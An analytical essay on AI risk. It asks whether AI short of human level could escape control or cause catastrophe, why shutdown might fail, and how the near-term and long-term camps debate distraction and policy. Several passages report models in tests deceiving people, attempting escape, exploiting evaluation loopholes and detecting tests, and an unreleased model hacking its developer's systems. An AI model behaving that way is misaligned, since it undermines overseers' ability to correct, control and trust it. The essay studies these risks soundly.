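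Humanity is the host in this analogy, but it resembles a species more than a single body, and a species is harder to kill. In 1950 Australia released the myxoma virus to control its rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years milder strains had become common, surviving rabbits had passed on their resistance, and the rabbit population survived. But a fungus that infects the skin of amphibians has probably wiped out about 90 species since the 1970s, helped by people who moved infected animals around the world. So a mindless organism can cause extinction, at least among animals that do not know what is killing them and cannot develop a treatment.

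Pathogens can do this without planning because they evolve. Each copy may differ slightly from the last. Most changes are useless or harmful, but a copy that happens to get past the host's defences leaves more descendants, and they inherit the change. After billions of trials, a virus can seem to have anticipated the immune system.

Ordinary software can copy itself very quickly but lacks this way of improving. In January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer doubled the number of machines it had infected about every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Its copies were identical, so network operators could block them all the same way, and six months earlier Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. Copies of a language model are usually identical too, because developers keep the model's internal numbers fixed after training,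 and changing them is expensive.

A self-copying AI system would therefore need a replacement for evolution. It might find new weaknesses by forming and testing hypotheses, as GPT-6 Astra did on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network. But then it would succeed through planning and learning, and the comparison with a virus was meant to show that it could succeed without them. Human developers could also replace evolution by copying and modifying the models that attract the most users. That kind of selection already happens, but it depends on people who can stop making copies.

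Physical growth is a further obstacle. A virus can copy itself using what is already in a cell, but large AI models run on specialised chips that only a few factories can make. To use up the Earth's resources, machines would have to run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw materials. A system that could organise all this would probably already have technological autonomy, so fast replication may not be a separate route for weak AI.

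### Planning and strategy without human-level breadth

Carlsmith names three properties that would make an AI system's power-seeking worth taking seriously. It has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it uses a model of how the world works to make and carry out plans to reach its objectives. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to show what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve. A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

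AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the game. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it chooses its own actions to advance an objective. Many useful systems would lack at least one of the three properties. Carlsmith notes that tasks such as translating text or classifying proteins don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness.

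Carlsmith says that these conditions don't require human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. But Carlsmith deliberately set the bar low, and expects that some systems that meet the conditions would not be very threatening, even in large numbers. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone can name a level of ability that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. If a more exact threshold were needed, Carlsmith would choose machines that can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is at least human level. The argument therefore supports the claim that general ability is unnecessary, but not the claim that low ability is enough, because the system has to beat the best people at something that matters.

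The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks researchers have given AGI too much weight. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (2021), he describes a camera that was supposed to follow the ball in a football match but followed a linesman's bald head instead. People often cite such mistakes as proof that machines lack common sense and that dangerous AI must be far away, but a machine could equally cite chess as proof that people lack common sense. Häggström argues that "common sense" tends to be a label for whatever people still do better than machines. By that definition, machines will lack it until they reach human level, so its absence can't show how far away that level is.

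Häggström proposes asking which abilities AI would need to seize power from people. Skill at building better AI is probably one, and language may be another, since people control much of the world by talking and writing. A system might master these and still have surprising gaps. One program became superhuman at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a maze, apparently without learning that a box pushed into a corner is stuck, which every human player soon notices. Häggström sees no clear argument that such gaps would stop AI from succeeding at a bigger task, such as taking over the world.

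The uneven abilities of the models of late 2026 fit this account well. But Sokoban is a poor guide to a struggle for power because it has no opponent, whereas people would look for a hostile system's blind spots and exploit them. Only some blind spots would be useful to them. They would gain little from a system miscounting mugs, but failing to realise that someone reads the computing bill might ruin the system's plans.

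### When people don't use the off switch

An off switch works well for a model that runs on known machines and that nobody urgently needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains why it may fail in other cases, even if the system does not resist. People may not recognise the danger in time. The harmful activity may involve several systems in different organisations, so that stopping one leaves the others running. Hospitals, banks and power companies may also depend on the system so heavily that turning it off would immediately do serious damage.

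Money can also discourage a shutdown. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the most powerful models run in corporate data centres, and that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. Customers can add to the pressure. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but users who had grown attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The model had made no plan to survive. Its users delayed its removal, but OpenAI kept control of the decision and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

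*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes much worse cases through fictional stories. In "The Corrupt Mediator", governments use AI to help negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to increase its own use, as a proxy for doing a good job. It settles the small disputes that trouble individual officials while making the agreements between their countries more and more complicated, until the governments can't handle foreign affairs without it. Trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent. The software needs some skill at negotiation, but it doesn't need to want power or understand its effect on the world.

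"The Production Web" is a story that starts with software recommending business decisions and ends with companies that need no people. Mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms trade mostly with each other, each pursuing some mixture of profit and growth. Even the firms' boards can't tell whether the companies still serve humanity. By the time everyone agrees that they don't, people depend on them for basic needs, and the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. No single company controls the web, so there is no single off switch. But the software and robots in the story can do almost any human job faster and more cheaply, which puts the AI at or above human level. The story shows how people could lose control without any one person or system planning it, but it doesn't show how weaker AI could cause that loss.

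Critch and Russell compare the AI industry with the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. The fossil fuel industry has no mind of its own, but oil companies' managers and lobbyists use their intelligence to resist these efforts. If people defended a harmful AI system in the same way, it could be hard to stop even if the system itself were quite simple.

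Dependence might protect such a system from being replaced, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the system does $5 billion of harm a year. Replacing it would cost $10 billion at first, and $5 billion more with every year that passes, as staff forget how to do the work and firms scrap their old equipment. For a government that looks four years ahead, replacement would prevent $20 billion of harm, so it is worth the cost only during the first two years. For a government that looks 20 years ahead, replacement would prevent $100 billion of harm and be worth the cost for 18 years. In either case, the system can become too expensive to replace without hiding or fighting. Under the government that looks four years ahead, this happens if the harm goes unnoticed for two years.

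People in this example could still stop the system if they were willing to pay. It would therefore not be prepotent, because Critch and Krueger use that word only for systems that cause changes people couldn't stop even if they all agreed to. They also mention, but set aside, the possibility that humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point and never do so. Weak AI fits that possibility much better than it fits prepotence. People would fail to stop it because of disagreement, cost or ignorance, and each of those can change, as they eventually did when Australia ended Robodebt.

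### Do people act on what they notice?

Carlsmith's case for dismissing weaker systems assumes that people who notice a problem will correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt this. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they recall that around 2010 some people expected the world to take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, but companies did not take them offline. Yudkowsky and Soares say the companies found a reason to dismiss each incident, for instance that the model was too incompetent to have succeeded.

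That reason may often have been correct, and it is also the reason for thinking that weak systems can't escape, but it becomes less reassuring as models improve. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were getting better at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had found loopholes in evaluations and could sometimes tell when they were being tested, which makes misbehaviour harder to notice. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model hacked some of the company's own systems. Some commentators blamed poor engineering, while others thought the incident could have ended much worse.

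### Which abilities are necessary?

Neither side's argument requires AI to match people at nearly everything. McAleese, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise planning and broad understanding, because a system that escapes correction has to outwit people who are trying to stop it. Carlsmith also requires planning and an understanding of power, but exceptional skill at only some tasks. For Critch and Krueger, any ability would be enough if it let AI change the world faster than people could respond. But their examples involve either extraordinary scientific ability or help from something else, such as evolution or human followers.

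A system well short of human-level breadth could therefore still escape human control if it were good enough at planning, anticipating opposition and at least one skill that brings power. It is much harder to see how a system that couldn't plan or anticipate opposition could escape by itself. Such a system could keep doing harm for years, but only while people kept it running.

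## Does it help to divide AI risks into near-term and long-term?

Most writers on AI tend to reserve "long-term" for risks from AI that matches or surpasses people, so they would call a simple program a near-term risk even if people kept running it for decades and it did lasting damage. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called experts who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI "presentists", and those who want it to go to radically transformative AI that may come later "futurists". The two groups have often treated each other as rivals for money and attention. Dividing risks into near-term and long-term also presupposes that grave harm requires human-level AI, because it groups extreme harm with advanced systems and lesser harm with today's.

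### Definitions without dates

Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) defines near-term AI as AI that already exists, or that developers have a clear path to building without a major breakthrough. It defines long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Neither definition contains a date. Baum considered six criteria, including chronology, certainty, urgency and the size of the effects. He chose feasibility to define near-term AI and capability to define long-term AI because people in the debate mostly use the terms that way.

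Near-term AI can stay in use for a long time. The US Air Force still flies B-52H bombers from the 1960s and plans to keep them through the 2050s. If it installed today's targeting software on them, the software could stay in service for three decades and still count as near-term AI, while human-level AI built next year would count as long-term.

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that writers use the two labels for four different things at once: how capable the AI is, when its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each of these is a matter of degree. In common use, "near-term" combines current systems with immediate and well-understood effects, while "long-term" combines much more advanced systems with distant, speculative and extreme ones. Many harms have some features of each group, as four examples from earlier sections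 show.

| Harm | Ability the AI needs | When it would happen | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's unlawful debts | Very low | 2015 to 2019, with compensation still to come | Well documented | Serious |
| Facial recognition that helps a government prevent protest | One narrow skill | Now, perhaps for generations | Short-term effect measured in China, lasting effect unknown | Serious, possibly worse |
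| A false missile warning that starts a nuclear war | Very low | Any day | False alarms documented, a resulting war hypothetical | Catastrophic, possibly existential |
| AI that escapes human control for good | Strong planning and at least one skill that brings power | Unknown | Speculative | Existential |

Only Robodebt and the escape from control fit the usual labels, and the escape fits only if it is far off. A false missile warning could come at any time from a machine much simpler than a chatbot, so its capability and timing make it near-term, but it is uncertain and severe, like the risks usually called long-term. Someone who studied only "near-term" harms because they are well understood would leave it out, as would someone who studied only "long-term" AI because the stakes are highest. Facial recognition is ordinary technology, but at worst it could keep a government in power long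 after people would otherwise have removed it.

Prunkl and Whittlestone worried most about this kind of gap. They asked, for example, whether injustice from current algorithms could have irreversible consequences for inequality. They chose to work mainly on the lasting effects of current and slightly better AI because others had neglected those effects. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* makes a similar complaint, with the example of AI in critical infrastructure, where an accident could kill many people without human-level AI.

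The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also lead people to misread each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which most experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. The researchers Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over whether work on the problem was important and could achieve anything yet, which a survey about dates couldn't settle.

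### What happens to the labels when AI improves quickly?

Baum warned that the boundaries would move, and by late 2026 they had moved a long way. People who agree with Brockman that OpenAI has reached AGI would classify a cyberattack with GPT-6 Astra tomorrow as a harm from long-term AI, while those who think the model falls short of human level would classify it as a harm from near-term AI. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* describes experts arguing over whether AGI is decades away or already here, so the next model is unlikely to end the disagreement.

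Progress has also weakened two older reasons for putting off work on advanced AI. Etzioni dismissed worries about AI that was unlikely to arrive within 25 years. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared such worries to fearing overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there. But researchers can now test models that break into well-defended simulated networks and help prove famous conjectures, though they still have to guess what later models will do.

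Another sceptical argument is based on what has happened so far. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) points out that sixty years after I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion, nobody had observed AI repeatedly improving itself or strategically pursuing goals against people's interests. Meanwhile, job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power were already visible. The paper concludes that people should become more sceptical of a near-term existential catastrophe.

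That conclusion gives the missing evidence too much weight. If an intelligence explosion requires AI that can do all of an AI researcher's work, both believers and sceptics would have expected no explosion in the decades when AI could do almost none of it, so its absence then supports neither side. The paper's data end in 2025, and the paper acknowledges that progress might still accelerate. In laboratory tests, models had already deceived people and tried to escape, although this is much weaker evidence than a real attempt to take power would be.

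The present harms are also less certain than the paper suggests. For example, hiring of young people has fallen, but economists haven't ruled out causes other than AI. A harm that is happening now can still be hard to attribute to AI.

### The distraction hypothesis

Some presentists go further and say that talk of existential risk makes present harms worse by taking attention away from them, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. The researcher Kate Crawford argued for it in *The New York Times* in 2016, calling such worries a distraction from discrimination by existing software. It became much more prominent in 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

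The journal *Nature* responded in June 2023 with an editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025), the editorial argued that such talk encourages countries to race for a supposedly all-powerful technology, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial also argued that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, so people with other concerns go unheard.

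Sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender made the argument more sharply in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They listed harms such as wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that companies misdirect regulators by publishing weak research about imaginary catastrophes. As an example, they cited a White House meeting in the summer of 2023 where AI companies made voluntary promises that Hanna and Bender considered toothless.

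Hanna and Bender also compared language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that give random answers, and denied that the models could reason. That comparison is less convincing now that a model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But their complaint about regulators doesn't depend on it, since a company could exaggerate a risk to gain time however capable its model was. Bender was still making the complaint in May 2026, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

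Several writers have replied that people can care about both near-term and long-term risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), Brauner and Chan argued that solving today's problems could help prevent extinction. In 2019, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh called the division itself a mistake, because decisions about today's AI can limit the choices people have later.

The philosopher Huw Price replied directly to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. NASA managers broke this rule in 1986 when they launched the space shuttle *Challenger* against the advice of engineers who feared that cold had damaged its seals, and seven people died. Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and suggests that an acceptable risk to the whole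 species should be lower still. Dismissing existential risk therefore requires very strong evidence that it is negligible, and Price doubts that the journal's editors had such evidence.

This is a good argument for taking the risk seriously, but it doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis, because a risk can deserve attention and still draw it away from something else. The rule also doesn't determine how many resources to devote to a danger once people have decided not to ignore it.

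Swoboda and colleagues tested the hypothesis more closely by breaking it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: more investment in AI, executives dominating policy, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians legislating for future systems. They asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it distracts from present harms.

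Investment did rise, for example, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Executives do dominate policy debates, but tobacco and energy executives did too, and they usually played risks down. Companies also worry a good deal about present embarrassments. In 2024 Google stopped its image generator from making pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones. That year California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

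Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, may do little to reduce existential risk, so people concerned about different dangers might want to spend the same budget differently. Their case rests mostly on selected examples, which can be read in more than one way. For example, Newsom vetoed the catastrophic-risk bill, but California's legislature had already spent time debating and passing it. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, but it is a reason to want experimental evidence too.

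### What alarming headlines do to people's worries

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, one about existential risks from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

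The first study had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. Not every study included all three questions.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. But participants in every group of the third study still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally.

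Under the distraction hypothesis, reading about existential risk should lower concern about immediate harm. In the first study, people who had read about existential risk instead rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm slightly higher than the control group did, by 0.18 points. The best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, where participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading about existential risk. Hoes and Gilardi had planned to test 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests some striking results will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-value for the fall was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

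The fall did not recur in the third study. The rating rose by 0.11 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero. The published figures imply a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of 0.1 or 0.2 points remains possible, but one of 0.42 does not fit the data well. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and each person rated every type of harm, not just one. It had no British participants, though, so it didn't repeat the second study exactly.

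The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. They can't show what years of such coverage would do. More importantly, participants can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but foundations and legislative committees have to divide limited money and time between them. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also take the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, and leave open whether distraction affects funding, regulators and the public agenda.

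### Did money and laws move away from present harms?

Few recent AI bills in US states are about catastrophe, which suggests that existential risk has not crowded present harms out of those legislatures. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) reports that 2.9% of state AI bills in 2025 concerned frontier or foundation models, the large models at the centre of most catastrophic scenarios, and 5.4% concerned AI safety. Even if every bill in both categories was about catastrophe, they made up only 8.3% of the total. Bills on governments' own use of AI made up 14.6%, high-risk and automated decisions 11.7%, and employment 9.6%. AEI's *More than 1000 AI Bills Later* reports that a University of Florida project, which sorted the year's bills differently, also found that government use was the largest topic, at 20%.

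States passed more laws on both kinds of harm in 2026. Two states had passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 another 14 had enacted similar ones, six controlled by Democrats and eight by Republicans, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a law against catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by the startup advocacy group Engine.

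Laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes do not fit neatly under "near-term" or "long-term" either. According to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, such measures cover incidents that could kill more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A single plane crash can kill more than 50 people, so a legislator who doubts that AI could ever end humanity could still vote for such a law.

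Counts of bills are limited evidence. Most bills never become law, and a short law with a well-funded regulator can matter more than a dozen without one. The counts also miss general laws against fraud or discrimination, which already apply to many present harms. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, for example, relies on an archive of AI laws that usually excludes them. Above all, nobody can observe how many laws on present harms the states would have passed if no one had talked about extinction. Interest in AI of every kind has grown since 2022, and that growth could hide some crowding out of laws on present harms.

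There is less evidence on funding. Swoboda and colleagues cite continued grants to organisations that work on present harms. In 2021, for instance, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after talk of extinction surged, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. These grants are evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but one foundation's grants can't show how all funders behaved.

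There is also some evidence that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues grant that the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk. They consider this natural for an international meeting, since climate summits likewise focus on global warming rather than local air pollution. Even so, the emphasis left less room for present harms on the summit's limited agenda. Distraction may therefore occur at particular meetings or in particular budgets without reducing overall attention to present harms.

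### Two groups of researchers

The division is easier to see among researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that contained at least one keyword from a safety or ethics list and that a language model also judged relevant. They counted a paper as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and as mixed if they came from both. They classified each author the same way, using the keywords in all of that author's papers.

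Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side, safety or ethics. Chance doesn't explain this separation. If the purely safety and purely ethics authors had chosen partners from the two groups at random, only about half of their collaborations would have been on the same side. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two sides.

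The number still makes the field look more divided than it is. Just over half of the repeat authors were classed as mixed, since one paper with keywords from both lists was enough to qualify. When Roytburg and Miller instead linked papers that shared authors, the same-side figure fell to 71.2%. Specialists in any field also tend to work with people who study the same thing, so a high same-side figure is not necessarily a sign of hostility.

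Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, classified 3,555 papers as ethics or safety based on their source. The ethics papers came from two conferences on AI ethics and fairness, and the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 safety laboratories and researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then used an AI model, GPT-6 Luna, to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. The model rated 95.4% of the papers as disengaged. Of the remaining 163, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 connected them substantially, and 32 attacked the other field's approach.

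The 95.4% figure counts papers that never mention the tensions between the fields as disengaged, even though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss those tensions. An engineer who writes about noise in a robot's sensors may have no reason to discuss racial bias. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers did not refer to the other field, and nobody knows how many of them should have.

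The scores also depended partly on judgement. The two researchers scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement became substantial after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, which may have made the model look more reliable than it was. The more useful finding is probably that fewer than 1% of the papers were openly confrontational, so the public quarrel between the camps poorly reflects most of their researchers' work.

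### What the division is good for

Separate fields can be useful when they need different evidence. A court can establish how many unlawful debts Robodebt raised, and researchers can measure whether a hospital's software ranks sick people unfairly. There are no past cases of AI permanently escaping human control, so researchers studying that risk have to rely on laboratory tests, analogies and scenarios. A rule that accepted only documented harms would exclude their work, but a plausible scenario is not enough to support a claim that a particular company discriminates.

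Ethics and safety research also differ in their methods. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that only ethics papers discussed designing systems with the people they affect, while most attempts to trace models' internal mechanisms were in safety papers. Someone who can find a hidden fault inside a language model may know little about why welfare claimants don't appeal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more joint work on shared problems but warn that forcing the fields to merge could weaken research that does better independently.

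The people at risk also differ. Present harms often fall on identifiable people who are already poor or suffer discrimination, and who can say what happened to them and what would put it right. Extinction would affect everyone, including people not yet born, who can't be consulted. Baum notes the irony that belief in human equality leads some people to fight racial bias today and others to put the future first, because future people would count equally and there could be far more of them. Better data about AI won't resolve that disagreement.

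These are reasons to have specialists, but they don't justify ranking one group's subject above the other's. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes the problems a narrow definition can cause. If "AI safety" means only preventing future catastrophes, funders will give research on present harms a low priority, and politicians who want advice on safety won't consult the people who know most about those harms. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting rules that would restrict what they do now. This would be a form of distraction, caused more by the narrow definition than by concern about extinction.

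People can also support the same policy for different reasons. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposes that the two camps back shared policies and leave their deeper dispute unsettled. Baum suggests starting with measures that would improve any AI, such as persuading more developers to take responsibility for how their work affects society. On the accumulative view of risk, present harms may be steps towards a catastrophe, which gives the camps another reason to cooperate. Some policies will still help with one danger and hinder work on another, even when both camps want to cooperate.

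For individual risks, the four questions that Prunkl and Whittlestone separated are more useful than the labels "near-term" and "long-term". A foundation that says it funds work on "long-term AI risk" could mean many things. If it says it funds work on deaths over the next five years from cyberattacks that use existing models, applicants know what it wants and critics know which assumptions to challenge.

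## What should policy aim at if harm can come before human-level AI?

A government has to divide its money and attention among all the kinds of harm that AI can cause. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policy should concentrate on the harm that people and organisations do with AI, and on making society more resilient to it. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

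### AI as an ordinary technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. A new ability changes little until someone builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners first used it as a substitute for steam power and only later redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Each of these stages gives governments and firms time to notice problems and intervene.

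On this view, catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does disastrous things that nobody intended, is the most speculative of AI's dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to test a system on small decisions before trusting it with large ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before it could threaten anyone's survival. But inequality, mass surveillance and a weaker free press can result from AI that works exactly as its users want. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think these systemic harms matter far more than the catastrophic ones if AI remains a normal technology. They compare the systemic harms with Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk but think these harms are "unlikely to be existential".

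Robodebt supports focusing policy on how institutions use technology, but it weakens confidence that governments will test systems before trusting them. The Australian government kept the obviously faulty scheme for about three years after public criticism began. If governments can be that careless with a scheme based on simple division, they may not always wait for proof that a more capable system works before they trust it.

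Narayanan restated the argument at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. In the talk, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he said that the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. His team had tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A company can safely automate work with a model that is right 70% of the time if the model always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, but not if it might fail unpredictably at any of them.

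He also argued that a world in which AI owned companies and hired and fired people would be dystopian even if the AI did what its makers intended. That is a reason to limit what people let AI do, however capable it is.

Part of the talk now looks wrong. Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great leaps of human scientific creativity, but four months later Claude helped Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis. The economic argument has held up better. Narayanan had expected AI to do best at tasks whose answers can be checked, as a computer can check a proof, and a proof doesn't change how a hospital or a welfare office works.

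### What the critics dispute

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, thinks AI will stop being a normal technology fairly soon. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its reply to the 2025 essay, predicted that AI would begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. It argued that slow adoption by cautious hospitals would do little to delay this, because the organisations that matter most are AI companies, governments and armies, which adopt new models quickly.

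The reply accepts that ordinary safeguards can control weak systems and buy time, but compares relying on them permanently to relying on a good password against a national intelligence service. The password keeps out most criminals, but an intelligence service has the skill and money to find another way in. Spy agencies therefore also try to make sure their own staff are loyal. Similarly, developers would have to give a superhuman system the right goals, because they couldn't count on containing it.

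The two sides also disagree about what to do with a danger nobody can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it was zero all along, as when astronomers find that an asteroid that seemed to be heading for Earth will miss. They don't count nuclear war as speculative. The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is hardly easier to measure, since two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. It also points out that in early March 2020, some people dismissed the danger of a COVID-19 pandemic because nobody had yet shown that the virus would spread as well elsewhere as it had in China.

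COVID-19 is a good example of why people shouldn't assume they are safe just because a danger is uncertain, but it was chosen with hindsight, as the AI Futures Project partly concedes by mentioning the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet. Neither case helps a government decide how much to spend on a danger that may never arrive.

The journalist Derek Thompson took a position between the two. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he granted that American growth and employment looked normal so far. He then asked what would happen if AI learned to build better AI, whereas cars and power stations never built better versions of themselves.

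Much of the dispute is about timing. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from November 2025, members of both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything that top humans can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious, so a policy that depends on either camp's dates is risky.

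### Restricting access to powerful models

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a defence against one kind of AI can make the other kind more dangerous. Their main example is non-proliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. A government might, for example, let only approved organisations use the most capable models and ban open-weight versions, which anyone can download and run.

Keeping dangerous models from being released for download should reduce misuse, because a criminal group that cannot use a model like GPT-6 Astra has to find hacking skill elsewhere. It should also make loss of control less likely, since officials could watch a handful of companies more closely than thousands of users. And it avoids an irreversible mistake, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

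But a small hospital or water company might be left off the approved list and lose a tool for finding weaknesses in its own network. Independent researchers would find it harder to study the models for dangerous behaviour. If everyone had to rely on the same few models, one flaw could affect all of them, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The approved companies would also gain power over everyone else, which is one of the systemic harms Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that focusing on keeping models from bad actors may divert money from repairing the systems those actors would attack.

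The restriction's effect depends on how long it lasts. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

Restricting access to a new model works much better if defenders get the model first and have the staff to use it. Suppose power companies need ten months to fix the weaknesses that the model can find. If everyone gets the model at once, the companies are exposed for ten months. If they get it four months before attackers do, they are exposed for six. But if the companies have to wait those four months too, they start repairs on the day attackers get the model and are still exposed for ten months, only later.

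Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions might help in the short run. They object to making restrictions the main defence, because a government that wants to keep dangerous abilities scarce will need stricter controls every time the technology gets cheaper. They argue that nuclear non-proliferation was easier to enforce because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas AI has no equivalent bottleneck. That holds for copying a finished model, but less so for training a leading one, which takes huge numbers of scarce chips. A government therefore has a better chance of slowing the development of new models than of containing those that have already spread.

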